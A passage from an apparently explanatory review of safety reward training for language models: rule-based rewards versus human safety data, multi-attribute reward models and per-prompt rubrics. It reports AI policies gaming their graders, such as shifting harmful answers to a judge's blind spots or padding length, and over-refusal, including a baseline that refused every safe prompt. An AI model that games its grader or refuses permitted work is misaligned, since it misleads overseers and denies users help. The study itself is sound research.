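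Training can also steer a policy towards a grader's rare errors. In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), a policy rewarded with a safety judge's probabilities shifted its harmful responses to cases where the judge was confidently wrong. OpenAI measured its grader's accuracy on synthetic responses, not on the trained policy's responses, so those figures cannot rule out the same problem. Evaluations by people and other classifiers are a better check.

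### The comparison with human safety data

The main experiment compared three large policies. The first was trained only on helpfulness data, which contained no unsafe requests. The second was also trained on human safety data, and the third used the rule-based reward with the synthetic examples.

The human safety data was good. The annotators had worked on similar prompts for several months and knew both policies. For each prompt, they sampled four responses, rated them from 1 to 7 under detailed guidelines and supplied an ideal response. Applying a written policy in this way is a more specific task than picking the response they preferred. Their ratings made up about 1% of the reward model's training data.

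Researchers on the team then judged responses from all three policies without being told which policy had written each one. They considered 283 of the prompts safe to answer and thought 70 deserved a hard refusal. The blinding may have been imperfect, because the policies had their own stock phrases. In the published examples, the rule-based policy refuses with "My apologies" and the human-data policy with "Sorry".

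The researchers summarised safety *S* and the share of safe prompts answered *U* with an F1 score, which is high only if both are high:

$$F_1 = \frac{2SU}{S+U}$$

OpenAI also used two public collections of prompts. WildChat contains real conversations with chatbots, from which OpenAI selected 790 unsafe prompts using its moderation model. XSTest contains harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

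| Policy | Safe responses, judged by people | Safe prompts answered, judged by people | F1 | Safe responses on WildChat | XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 | 69.3% | 99.5% |
| Human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| Rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 | 96.0% | 99.5% |

The human-data policy declined to discuss strategy for stealing a base in baseball, while the other two answered. All three policies scored about the same on four standard tests of general ability.

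The rule-based policy's F1 score is 5.4 points higher than the human-data policy's, a difference too large to be sampling noise. It is 1.3 points higher than the helpfulness-only policy's, but those two scores have standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8, so that difference could be chance.

The helpfulness-only policy was 93.6% safe in the human evaluation but only 69.3% safe on WildChat. The human safety score appears to include responses to harmless prompts, which would help explain the gap. Mu and colleagues define the score as the share of responses without disallowed content, and the published percentages fit 21 unsafe responses out of 330 for the helpfulness-only policy and 9 out of 330 for the rule-based one. If all of these were replies to the 70 or so prompts that deserved refusal, the two policies answered about 30% and 13% of those prompts unsafely. The helpfulness-only rate is then close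 to its 31% on WildChat, but the rule-based rate is still well above its 4%, though it depends on only nine responses. In any case, the rule-based policy's human safety score of 97.3% overstates how reliably it handled dangerous requests.

### Improvement or redistribution

Compared with helpfulness data alone, the rules reduced unsafe responses on WildChat from 30.7% to 4.0%, and the policy still answered 99.5% of the XSTest prompts. In human evaluations, the share of safe prompts it answered was 1.1 percentage points lower, which is within the margin of error.

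In the human evaluation, the rule-based policy refused safe prompts 12.3 percentage points less often than the policy trained on human safety data, but gave unsafe responses 2.7 points more often. If a developer weighs these rates directly, the rules are better unless an unsafe response is more than about 4.5 times as bad as a needless refusal. On the public prompts, the rules' lead almost disappears. With the rules, refusals on XSTest were 4.0 points lower and unsafe responses on WildChat were 3.8 points higher. F1 scores calculated from these two rates are 97.7 for the rules and 97.6 for human data.

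F1 weights both rates equally, which few developers would do for a real product. Someone who considers bomb instructions ten times as bad as an unhelpful refusal would prefer the human-data policy on either set of prompts. But harmless requests may be far more common than unsafe ones. If users send ten borderline but safe requests for every unsafe one, needless refusals count ten times as much, and the rules look better again.

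The human-data policy's over-refusal rate was 15.3% in the human evaluation but 4.5% on XSTest. XSTest supplied 198 of the safe prompts in the human evaluation, and the policy probably refused about nine of those. That leaves more than 30 refusals among the 85 or so other safe prompts, which came from WildChat. The moderation model had flagged these WildChat prompts as unsafe, but the researchers judged them safe. Human data therefore made the policy most overcautious about requests that even a specialised classifier misjudged.

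The researchers calculated the WildChat and XSTest figures in the table from the same propositions they used to train the rule-based policy, but first converted the probabilities into yes-or-no labels. Other graders gave similar results. A GPT-4 classifier gave the same XSTest results for the human-data and rule-based policies. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, classified 98.8% of the human-data policy's WildChat responses as safe, compared with 95.2% for the rule-based policy, so it classified the rule-based policy's responses as unsafe about four times as often.

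### A baseline that refused everything

The human-data policy in the table is a second attempt. The first refused every safe prompt in the evaluation and so achieved a perfect safety score.

The researchers traced the excess refusals to the mix of examples in the safety data. Refusals were the best responses to unsafe prompts. The annotators should also have included some badly rated refusals of safe prompts, but only about a third of those prompts had one. As a result, the data contained three times as many well-rated refusals as badly rated ones. The reward model gave refusals of safe prompts almost the same score as helpful answers, and the policy learned to refuse because refusing reliably earned reward. The safety data had this effect even though it was only 1% of the reward model's training data.

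To stop the policy from refusing everything, the researchers replaced one response to each safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. The new policy still refused 15.3% of safe prompts in the human evaluation. Another round of corrections might have lowered that rate. The researchers had revised the grader's prompts over several cycles, so part of the gap between human data and rules may reflect how much work went into each.

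Mu and colleagues argue that their rules avoid the problem because the grader penalises a needless refusal whenever the policy produces one. This is an advantage because an annotator's omission can go unnoticed until training ends, whereas testing on labelled responses reveals a prompt that misclassifies refusals. But the synthetic data also helps avoid the problem, since its designers specified which kinds of good and bad responses every prompt would have. They could have given the annotators the same specification.

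Rules also needed less human labelling. The researchers trained another policy on only 518 human-rated responses, the same number they had labelled for the rules. This policy did slightly worse than both the rule-based policy and the one trained on the full human data. They caution that a different group of annotators produced these labels, so the comparison is only a rough estimate.

### Tests of control

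The strongest evidence that rules give developers control comes from experiments on medium-sized policies, in which the researchers changed one part of the system at a time. The appendix that reports these results has a labelling problem. It lists the human-data policy as answering 99.3% of safe prompts and being safe 75.3% of the time, the reverse of what the main text describes. Swapping the two column headings fixes this for most rows, so the table below swaps them.

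| Reward for the medium-sized policy | Safe responses | Safe prompts answered | Hard refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 84.9% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Human safety data | 99.3% | 75.3% | 93.8% |
| Human safety data plus rules | 96.2% | 91.7% | 83.5% |
| Helpfulness plus rules, fitted weights | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Helpfulness plus rules, hand-set weights | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
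| Helpfulness plus rules, hand-set weights × 10 | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |

The cleanest comparison in the study is between the human-data reward model with and without the rules, because nothing else about the training changed. Adding the rules raised the share of safe prompts answered by 16 points and lowered safety by 3. The rules made this overcautious policy less cautious, whereas they had made the helpfulness-only policy more cautious.

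The researchers also added rules to a reward model trained on outdated safety data. They report that safety improved and over-refusals fell by 10 points. For these two policies, the appendix matches the main text under its original headings, so swapping the headings cannot be the whole correction. Whichever heading belongs to each figure, both figures rose when the rules were added, from 80.1% to 90.8% and from 96.8% to 97.9%. This supports the claim that rules can update a model's behaviour without new human labels.

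Multiplying the hand-set rule weights by ten raised the share of refusals in the ideal style from 2.9% to 67.5%. It also raised safety by 2.4 points but lowered the share of safe prompts the policy answered by 2.6 points. Fitted weights led to fewer refusals than either set of hand-set weights. But the F1 scores of the three policies were between 92.9 and 94.1, with standard errors of nearly 1 point, so fitting mainly changed the balance between unsafe responses and refusals of safe prompts.

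The human-data policy did better on style, giving ideal hard refusals 93.8% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the rule-based policy. This is surprising because the rules describe that style in detail, and the propositions used to train the rule-based policy were also used to grade this test. Well-instructed annotators can evidently convey detailed requirements through their ratings too, at least when there are thousands of ratings.

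Developers can also shift the balance by changing the mix of training prompts instead of the reward. When the researchers increased the ratio of hard-refusal prompts to safe ones in reinforcement learning, the policy became safer and refused more. Its soft refusals were poor in style at first, when there was about one soft-refusal prompt for every four safe prompts. Using roughly equal numbers improved them without harming the other safety measures. A developer with a single reward model could adjust the prompts in the same way.

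This matters for the main comparison because the two mixes differed slightly. By the human labels, the prompts included 2,679 safe requests and 2,679 that deserved a hard refusal. By the automatic labels used for the rules, the counts were 2,855 and 2,537, which favours answering. The researchers acknowledge the mismatch and say they kept the prompts the same for both policies.

The synthetic fine-tuning examples also account for part of the result. A policy that received the examples but no rule reward was safe 89.2% of the time, up from 84.9% with helpfulness training alone. Adding the rule reward raised this to 94.5%, so the examples produced a little under half of the gain. With the rule reward but no examples, the policy answered only 88.8% of safe prompts, compared with 93.7% for the full method.

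OpenAI, which has also used these rewards for released models, says that developers can update them quickly by changing or adding rules. However, none of its experiments tested whether changing a single rule shifts the matching behaviour and no other. Refitting the weights takes minutes, but a developer must still train the policy again to see the effect.

### Source, specificity and route

The rule-based policy differed from the human-data policy in three main ways. Its feedback came from a language model instead of people, consisted of answers to narrow questions instead of a rating from 1 to 7, and entered the reward directly, whereas the human ratings were first used to train a reward model. Any of these differences could explain why the rule-based policy refused less.

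Mu and colleagues could have used the rules to rank responses and trained a reward model on the rankings. They expected this to lose some of the rules' detail but did not test it. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025), which cites OpenAI's 21 rules, trains a reward model from rules. A separate model selects the rules on which two responses differ most, and the scores on those rules decide which response the reward model should prefer. The paper reports that small Llama models trained with this reward did well on a safety benchmark, so a reward model can retain at least some of what the rules specify.

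Testing the effect of specificity would require one grader that reads the whole policy and rates the response from 1 to 7, as the annotators did. Mu and colleagues used propositions because they observed that language models are less accurate at this kind of rating than at narrow classification. However, they give no figures and did not train a model with such a grader. Kundu and colleagues had found that large models could label responses usefully with a single general principle, so it is not obvious what the test would show.

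Research on content moderation offers some indirect evidence that a whole-policy grader might be accurate overall but neglect particular rules, in which case separate questions would help most with those rules. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) compared one prompt containing four policies with 40 clauses to a separate prompt for each policy. Accuracy fell on the policies near the end of the combined prompt. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) found that adding more policy text raised accuracy on average, but much more for some categories of content than for others.

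Asking questions in separate prompts costs more than combining them in one. In the moderation study, screening 50,000 comments cost about $762 with the combined prompt and $1,137 with separate prompts that included examples. Mu and colleagues' hard-refusal reward uses 15 propositions, each with its own prompt, for every response the policy writes in training.

Separate prompts also leave each question's wording to the developer. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested whether safety judges give the same verdict when the policy is reworded without changing its meaning. The judges' reliability differed by about a factor of ten, a gap that ordinary accuracy scores did not reveal. Rewording a proposition such as "contains judgmental language" could also change the verdict, and OpenAI's accuracy figures cover only the final wording of each proposition.

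Mu and colleagues expect their method to suit requirements that people can state as clear rules. Propositions describing a good essay would be harder to write, so for such tasks they propose using rules for specific requirements, such as avoiding slang, and human preferences for overall coherence. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) takes a similar approach. On harmless prompts, it averages a general reward model's score with the verdict of GPT-5-mini, which checks only whether the response is a refusal.

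## Benchmark tests of reward models that score several attributes

OpenAI's grader needed a separate prompt for each proposition. A multi-objective head takes much less compute, because one network predicts every rating in a single pass over the prompt and response. Researchers have tested these models mostly on benchmarks, where the model has to pick the better of two existing responses.

### One network with several outputs

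The designer starts with a language model and removes the layer that predicts the next word. What remains turns a prompt *x* and a response *y* into a long list of numbers, *f*(*x*,*y*), called features. The rating for each attribute is a weighted sum of these features. Training adjusts the weights *W* to bring the predictions close to the ratings **r** in the data:

$$\min_{W} \; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert W^\top f(x,y) - \mathbf{r} \rVert_2^2$$

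If a response has ratings of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for verbosity, and the model predicts 0.6 and 0.3, the loss is 0.04 + 0.01, or 0.05.

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built ArmoRM this way from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They argue that turning ratings into preferences discards information, since a pair rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3.

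The team merged eight datasets covering 19 attributes, from honesty to code readability, and put all the ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. No response had all 19 ratings, so training skipped the missing ones. People rated some datasets and GPT-4 rated others, under different instructions. The team therefore kept two versions of helpfulness as separate attributes, and also kept correctness separate from the very similar "truthfulness", so the 19 outputs represent fewer than 19 distinct qualities.

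The researchers took the features from a Bradley-Terry reward model, which they froze before fitting the 19 outputs. Each attribute score is therefore a different weighted sum of the same features, which were shaped by training on a single preference score. If those features do not distinguish true claims from plausible but false ones, none of the 19 outputs can.

### Correcting for length and weighting by prompt

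Most of ArmoRM's attributes correlated strongly with verbosity. Suppose a longer response raises the score on attribute *i* by *bᵢ*. If the weights are positive and add up to 1, the total rises by the weighted average of the *bᵢ*, which is at least the smallest *bᵢ*. If every attribute rewards length, a policy can therefore raise its total score by padding its responses, whatever the positive weights are. No attribute offsets the bias in the others, and averaging does not remove an error that all the graders share.

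ArmoRM therefore subtracts a multiple of the predicted verbosity rating from each attribute score:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i \, r_{\text{verbose}}, \qquad \text{with } \lambda_i \text{ chosen so that } \operatorname{Corr}(r_i', r_{\text{verbose}}) = 0$$

With ordinary (Pearson) correlation, λᵢ equals the correlation between the two scores multiplied by the ratio of their standard deviations. If helpfulness and verbosity have a correlation of 0.6 and standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.18, λ is 0.6 × 0.15/0.18 = 0.5. The researchers instead used Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, and chose λ using responses from one dataset, UltraFeedback.

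A small network called a gate then sets the weights. Its only input is the model's features for the prompt, and its outputs *gᵢ* are never negative and add up to 1:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\, r_i'(x,y)$$

The team trained the gate on ten sets of preference judgements with the Bradley-Terry loss and kept the rest of the model fixed, so the weights come from overall preferences rather than a developer's decision about what matters.

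An example with three attributes and made-up numbers shows how the steps work. The λ values are 0.1 for safety, 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.4 for correctness. When a user asks how to break into a neighbour's flat, the gate assigns weights of 0.70 to safety, 0.20 to helpfulness and 0.10 to correctness. When another asks for 17 × 24, the weights are 0.05, 0.25 and 0.70, in the same order.

| Prompt and response | Safety | Helpfulness | Correctness | Verbosity | Score before length correction | Score after |
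|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in: short refusal | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Break-in: full instructions | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| 17 × 24: "408" | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 17 × 24: a page of working that ends in 418 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.46 |

The result on the break-in prompt depends on the gate, because with the weights from the mathematics prompt, the instructions would outscore the refusal by 0.48 to 0.39. On the mathematics prompt, the result depends on the length correction, since the model's uncorrected score for the long wrong answer is slightly too high.

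The correction also penalises length that a response needs. If the page of working had ended in 408 and scored 0.95 for correctness, its corrected score would be 0.60, still below the bare answer's. Preferring the shorter response may be right for a multiplication but not for a request to prove a theorem, and λ is the same for both. The gate's weights depend only on the prompt, so it cannot give safety more weight when a harmless question gets a dangerous answer.

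### ArmoRM's results in 2024

RewardBench, the usual test at the time, contains 2,985 comparisons between a better and a worse response. A reward model gets a comparison right if it scores the better response higher. The Chat-Hard category pairs good responses with very good ones. The overall score in this table also includes some older test sets at half weight.

| Model | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
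|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, 8 billion parameters | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 |
| The Bradley-Terry model that supplied its features | 83.6 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
| Nvidia's attribute model, 340 billion parameters | 89.3 | 95.8 | 87.1 | 91.5 | 93.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo as a judge | 84.2 | 95.3 | 74.3 | 87.2 | 86.9 |

ArmoRM nearly matched a model more than 40 times its size. Its lead over the Bradley-Terry model is harder to interpret, because ArmoRM was trained further on about 585,000 rated responses and a million preference pairs. About 80,000 of those pairs came from a dataset of step-by-step mathematics, which could explain much of the gain in reasoning. Wang, Xiong and colleagues reported no ablation of the gate or the length correction, so their results do not show how much either contributed.

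### Ratings and preferences on the same responses

A fairer test needs both kinds of label for the same responses, which Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) at Nvidia collected for *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then said which of two responses they preferred and how strongly. The researchers trained reward models on each kind of label, all starting from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model.

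They also changed the Bradley-Terry loss to use the strength of each preference, *m*, which runs from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better":

$$\mathcal{L} = -m \log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

A strong preference therefore counts as much as three slight ones.

| Labels used in training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Ratings on five attributes | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 |
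| Preferences without strength | 91.5 |
| Preferences with strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then preferences with strength | 93.7 |
| Preferences with strength, then helpfulness ratings | 92.2 |

Adding four attributes to helpfulness gave no visible benefit in ranking responses on RewardBench. The five-attribute model scored 0.6 points lower, even though the researchers chose its weights by searching RewardBench itself, trying values from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1 for each attribute (about four million combinations). The difference is small, given that sampling error on a score near 93 is roughly half a point and that the researchers picked each model's best saved version by its RewardBench score.

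The datasets matched closely but not perfectly. The team dropped pairs on which annotators disagreed widely or had no clear preference, leaving 6,766 pairs for training, while the rating models trained on ratings for about 20,000 responses.

Ratings and preferences seemed to contain different information. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Training on preferences after helpfulness ratings raised the score from 93.0 to 93.7, whereas training on pairs derived from the ratings left it at 92.9. So the gain came from asking people the broader question of which response they preferred.

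Developers can also use predicted ratings to discard every response below a chosen level, a use that ranking tests cannot measure. This works because the rating scale is fixed, with a predicted helpfulness of 4 meaning "perfectly helpful". Bradley-Terry scores have no such fixed scale, and those of Nvidia's best preference model ran from −33.5 to 2.7 on the benchmark.

### Training on preferences and attributes together

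Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained on both kinds of label at once. Their model, SMORM, has one output for preference and several for attributes, and adds the two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(w_S^\top (f(x,y_c) - f(x,y_r))\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert W_M^\top f(x',y') - \mathbf{r} \rVert_2^2$$

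Here σ is the Bradley-Terry curve, and *y_c* and *y_r* are the chosen and rejected responses. Both losses update the shared features *f*, whereas ArmoRM's features stayed frozen. The preference pairs and the rated responses (*x*′, *y*′) can come from different datasets.

The paper proves that, once training has converged, the average predicted attribute score *r_m* has a floor that rises with the preference score *r_s*:

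$$r_m(x,y) \ge c \, r_s(x,y) - \varepsilon$$

With *c* = 0.3 and ε = 0.2, a response with a preference score of 2 would have an average attribute score of at least 0.4. The main assumption, that preferred responses tend to have higher total ratings, is plausible, but the guarantee is weak. The assumption allows *c* to be zero, and a large ε would also make the lower bound meaningless. The bound applies to the average, so a high score for coherence can offset a low one for correctness. Both sides of the inequality are predictions, and a response that exploits flaws in the shared features could score well on both.

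According to a second theorem, joint training makes both outputs more accurate than separate training, given enough data. The experiments mostly support this. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, 40,000 preference pairs and Nvidia's ratings, joint training raised the attribute outputs' RewardBench score from 66.0 to 79.9. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a model detects subtle errors despite differences in style, the score rose from 52.0 to 64.4. Guessing would give 50, so the attribute model trained alone had learned almost nothing useful for that test. With the larger UltraFeedback dataset, however, joint training lowered accuracy on Chat-Hard, from 65.1 to 61.0 for the Mistral model.

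These scores come from a plain average of the attributes. When Zhang and colleagues added a gate like ArmoRM's, a model built from the same starting point and datasets scored 89.0 on RewardBench instead of 79.9. This comparison is the closest substitute for the missing ablation of ArmoRM, and it suggests that the choice of weights matters a great deal. An average over Nvidia's attributes rewards verbosity and complexity, which users may not want. The gate also learned from preference pairs, so some of the gain may come from the preference information in those pairs.

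The same paper tested for reward hacking. The researchers optimised a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy against each reward model and measured the results with a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, a method similar to that of Gao and colleagues. In one test, the policy's prompts were not drawn from the reward models' training data. To keep the comparison fair, the team used attribute ratings only for responses already in the preference data, so SMORM received extra labels but no extra text.

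In that test, the gold score rose steadily with SMORM under both PPO and best-of-*n* sampling. ODIN, an earlier method that corrects only for length by separating it from quality, raised the gold score modestly under best-of-*n* but lowered it under PPO. The team also averaged the scores of a separately trained preference model and attribute model. This worked well under PPO, but did worse than the preference model alone under best-of-*n*. Zhang and colleagues blame the weak attribute model.

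SMORM's preference output worked about as well alone as when averaged with the attribute scores. The attributes therefore seem to have helped by improving the features during training, not by acting as extra checks on the policy. A developer could train on detailed ratings and still use a single score as the reward.

The test has limits. Best-of-*n* sampling stopped at 405 samples, a KL divergence of about 5, while Gao and colleagues went to 60,000 samples, a divergence of about 10, so hacking could appear later. The gold model was also trained on preference data and may share errors with the models it was used to evaluate. Among the stronger Mistral reward models, even the ordinary preference model showed no clear hacking on prompts from a different dataset. The team also did not train a version on helpfulness ratings alone. Given Nvidia's results, absolute ratings of one broad quality might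 have worked as well as ratings of five.

### Experts without attribute labels

Some reward models learn their own components from ordinary preferences. These components are outputs called experts, and a router weights them according to the prompt. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) examined what such experts learn, using features from a frozen 3-billion-parameter reward model. On Reddit data, a conventional version with five experts weighted them almost equally on every prompt, so it made little use of the differences between them. The experts' judgements correlated at 0.59 on average.

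The researchers then added three penalties to the loss, without changing the design of the model. One discourages the router from spreading its weight over many experts for a single prompt. Another discourages it from using the same expert for every prompt. A third penalises correlation between experts' judgements, where Δₖ is the gap between expert *k*'s scores for the chosen and rejected responses:

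$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}} = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j} \operatorname{corr}(\Delta_i,\Delta_j)^2$$

The average correlation fell to 0.01. On its own kind of prompt, such as cooking or legal questions, each expert was now 5.6 percentage points more accurate than the average expert. Overall accuracy fell from 72.9% to 70.2%, slightly below the 70.7% of a model with one output. The researchers attribute the drop mainly to the router, which often failed to pick the best expert for broad academic and professional questions. On a larger and more varied dataset, with 20 experts, the drop was only about one point.

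Each of these experts specialises in a kind of request, such as competition mathematics or requests for illegal help, and the router usually gives most of the weight to one or a few of them. They therefore don't act as independent checks on a response, despite their low correlation. If the mathematics expert scores long proofs too highly, the cooking expert will seldom have enough weight to offset the error.

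### Steering by changing the weights

Scoring attributes separately should let developers change what a trained reward model favours without retraining it. Wang, Xiong and colleagues give the example of a score that is 40% helpfulness and 60% length, which a developer could change to helpfulness alone. They did not test this, and it would work only if the helpfulness score did not also reward length.

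*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* tests reward models on pairs of responses in which two attributes, such as clarity and creativity, favour opposite choices. The researchers trained models with ten experts on 40 such attributes and found the expert most closely associated with each one. They then raised that expert's weight and reduced the others in proportion. The version with penalties corrected more than 60% of the pairs it had got wrong with the expert switched off when that expert was given all the weight. Averaged over four weight settings, this version beat the best alternative by 4.2 percentage points. Randomly chosen experts also changed many choices, so part of the effect came from having experts that differ.

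The researchers also found few unwanted changes, but they counted them only among pairs where the model had already chosen the response that suited the target attribute. The low count shows that steering towards creativity rarely reversed choices that were already creative. It does not measure the effect on clarity, which could not have stayed the same because, in pairs that contrast the two attributes, every switch to the more creative response is a switch away from the clearer one. Similarly, in Wu and colleagues' fine-grained policies, changing the weight on relevance also changed the share of true sentences.

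In another experiment, 50 example preferences replaced the manual setting of weights. The researchers froze the experts and adjusted only the router, separately for each of seven attributes:

| Reward model | Accuracy after adjustment | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with penalties | 72.1% | +25.8 |
| Conventional experts | 53.5% | +9.6 |
| ArmoRM | 42.9% | +0.6 |

ArmoRM chose the more humorous response only 14% of the time, both before and after the procedure. None of its 19 attributes measures humour, so the procedure had no suitable weight to raise. That can't be the whole explanation, because ArmoRM's accuracy did not change on five of the seven attributes tested. The procedure may hardly have changed its gate. The advantage of the penalties also depended on the data. When the models had trained on votes from LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots, experts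 with penalties reached 79.2%, compared with 78.7% for conventional experts.

The researchers tested the steering on trained policies only in a small trial. They trained 3-billion-parameter Llama policies with the reward adjusted for creativity or scientific rigour, and compared each with a policy trained on the unadjusted reward. A language-model judge preferred the creative policy on creativity in 53.0% of 200 cases and the comparison policy in 45.5%. For rigour, the figures were 52.0% and 44.5%. Differences of this size would arise by chance about 30% of the time if the policies were equally good. The judge also slightly favoured the steered policies on overall quality, but the researchers did not measure whether the creative policy had become less accurate.

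### From ranking responses to training a policy

RewardBench and RM-Bench test reward models on responses collected in advance, so a model can score well despite rare flaws that a policy would find in training. The benchmarks also check only which response scores higher, while reinforcement learning depends on how much higher. Multiplying all of a model's scores by ten would leave its RewardBench result unchanged, but in training it would have the same effect as dividing the KL penalty by ten. Results also depend on the source of the labels. Nvidia's best model came within 2.2 points of its strongest rival on the human-labelled Chat-Hard subsets, but was 11 to 19 points behind on those labelled by GPT-4. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the rival had learned GPT-4's preferences from its training data.

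A reward model's benchmark score can be only loosely related to the results of training with it. In one experiment, a single reward model that scored 94.1 on RewardBench was used to train the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model separately with PPO and with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm. Before this training, the Llama model scored 55.7 on Arena Hard, where a GPT-4 judge compares answers to difficult prompts. PPO raised the score to 58.6. REINFORCE raised it to 85.0, with answers about a fifth longer than PPO's.

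The team also ran PPO with an older reward model that predicts the five attributes and scores 88.8 on RewardBench. The resulting policy scored 49.3 on Arena Hard, below the model it started from, although it improved from 8.22 to 8.71 on MT Bench, another test of helpfulness. Its answers were about 13% shorter than the starting model's. Nvidia built that reward model on an older version of Llama, so the comparison does not show whether the attributes, their weights or the weaker base model caused the lower score.

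## Training on rubrics written for each prompt

OpenAI could use the same 21 propositions for thousands of prompts because refusals resemble one another. Answers to medical questions vary more, so a fixed list can include a criterion for accuracy but not one for the dose a particular patient needs. In 2025, several teams instead gave each prompt its own rubric. Language models wrote most of the criteria because writing tens of thousands of rubrics by hand would have cost too much.

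### Who writes the criteria

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave a language model each question with a reference answer and asked it for 7 to 20 criteria. This produced about 20,000 rubrics each for medicine and science, with an average of 7.5 criteria per rubric. A policy trained on rubrics that o3-mini wrote using reference answers scored 35.9% on HealthBench, which checks answers to health questions against criteria from clinicians, compared with 32.4% when o3-mini wrote the rubrics without reference answers.

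Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, created checklists by having four small models answer each instruction and a larger one list the ways such answers could fail. When they compared checklists by hand for 50 instructions, they preferred these in 56% of cases, against 38% for checklists based on the instruction alone. In *QUBRIC* (2026), the rubric writer sees a stronger and a weaker answer and identifies what the better one got right. Ranasinghe, Pakin and O'Malley, in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, derived criteria from scientific documents that the grader can consult but the policy never sees.

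Model-written criteria tend to be lenient. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to act safely, compared rubrics from three models with a human-revised version on 200 training examples. The revised rubrics were generally stricter, mainly because people had tightened vague or permissive items.

### Marking and adding up

Each criterion needs a weight. Gunjal and colleagues had the writer label every criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8. Viswanathan and colleagues let the writer choose any weight from 0 to 100.

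A grader then marks the response on each criterion, most simply with a yes or no. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) also allows half credit and uses a program to grade some criteria. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests attaching a small classifier to a frozen judge to estimate the probability that the response meets each criterion.

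If *cⱼ* is the mark on criterion *j* and *wⱼ* its weight, the reward is:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

One of the medical questions in *Rubrics as Rewards* is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a total need of 780 milliequivalents (mEq) but recommends starting with about 150. The table contains a version of the published rubric shortened to five items, with marks for an invented answer that recommends 400 mEq but is otherwise correct.

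| Criterion | Category | Weight | Mark | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the correct formula | Essential | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq in four hours | Essential | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Explains why the first dose is only a partial correction | Important | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Recognises the test result as severe acidosis | Optional | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Warns of the danger of correcting too fast | Pitfall | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
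| Total | | 3.8 | | 2.8 |

The reward is 2.8/3.8, or 0.74. An answer that gives the right dose, explains it and adds the warning, but leaves out the formula and the test result, gets only 0.66. The instructions for writing these rubrics define an essential item as one whose absence makes the response invalid, but a weighted sum does not enforce this.

Gunjal and colleagues trained their policy with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt, 16 in their case, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose a group contains the two answers above and a third that meets only the formula and test-result items, for a reward of 0.34. GRPO would then reinforce the answer with the wrong dose twice as strongly as the one with the right dose.

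A criterion that every response in the group meets has no effect, because it raises each score and the average by the same amount. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) argues that fixed weights ignore this because they express how much a criterion should matter, not how well it distinguishes the current responses. The paper replaces the weighted sum with a statistical model of the whole pattern of verdicts and reports rubric scores that are on average 1.7 points higher than ordinary GRPO's across four datasets.

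### One score or several from the same rubric

*Rubrics as Rewards* also tested whether the grader needs to mark each criterion separately. For one policy, the grader rated each response from 1 to 10 without a rubric. For another, it read the prompt's whole rubric and gave a single rating on the same scale. For a third, it marked each criterion, and the researchers added the marks using the fixed weights. GPT-4o-mini was the grader and Qwen2.5-7B the starting model for all three.

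The single rating with the rubric in view lets the experiment separate the effect of knowing the criteria from the effect of judging them one at a time. Compared with an unaided rating, item-by-item marking changes both, while a single rating with the rubric changes only what the grader knows. Its advantage over the unaided rating therefore measures the value of writing the criteria down, and any further advantage for item-by-item marking would measure the value of grading them separately.

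The first version of the paper gives these scores, in percent:

| What the grader saw besides the response | How it scored | HealthBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
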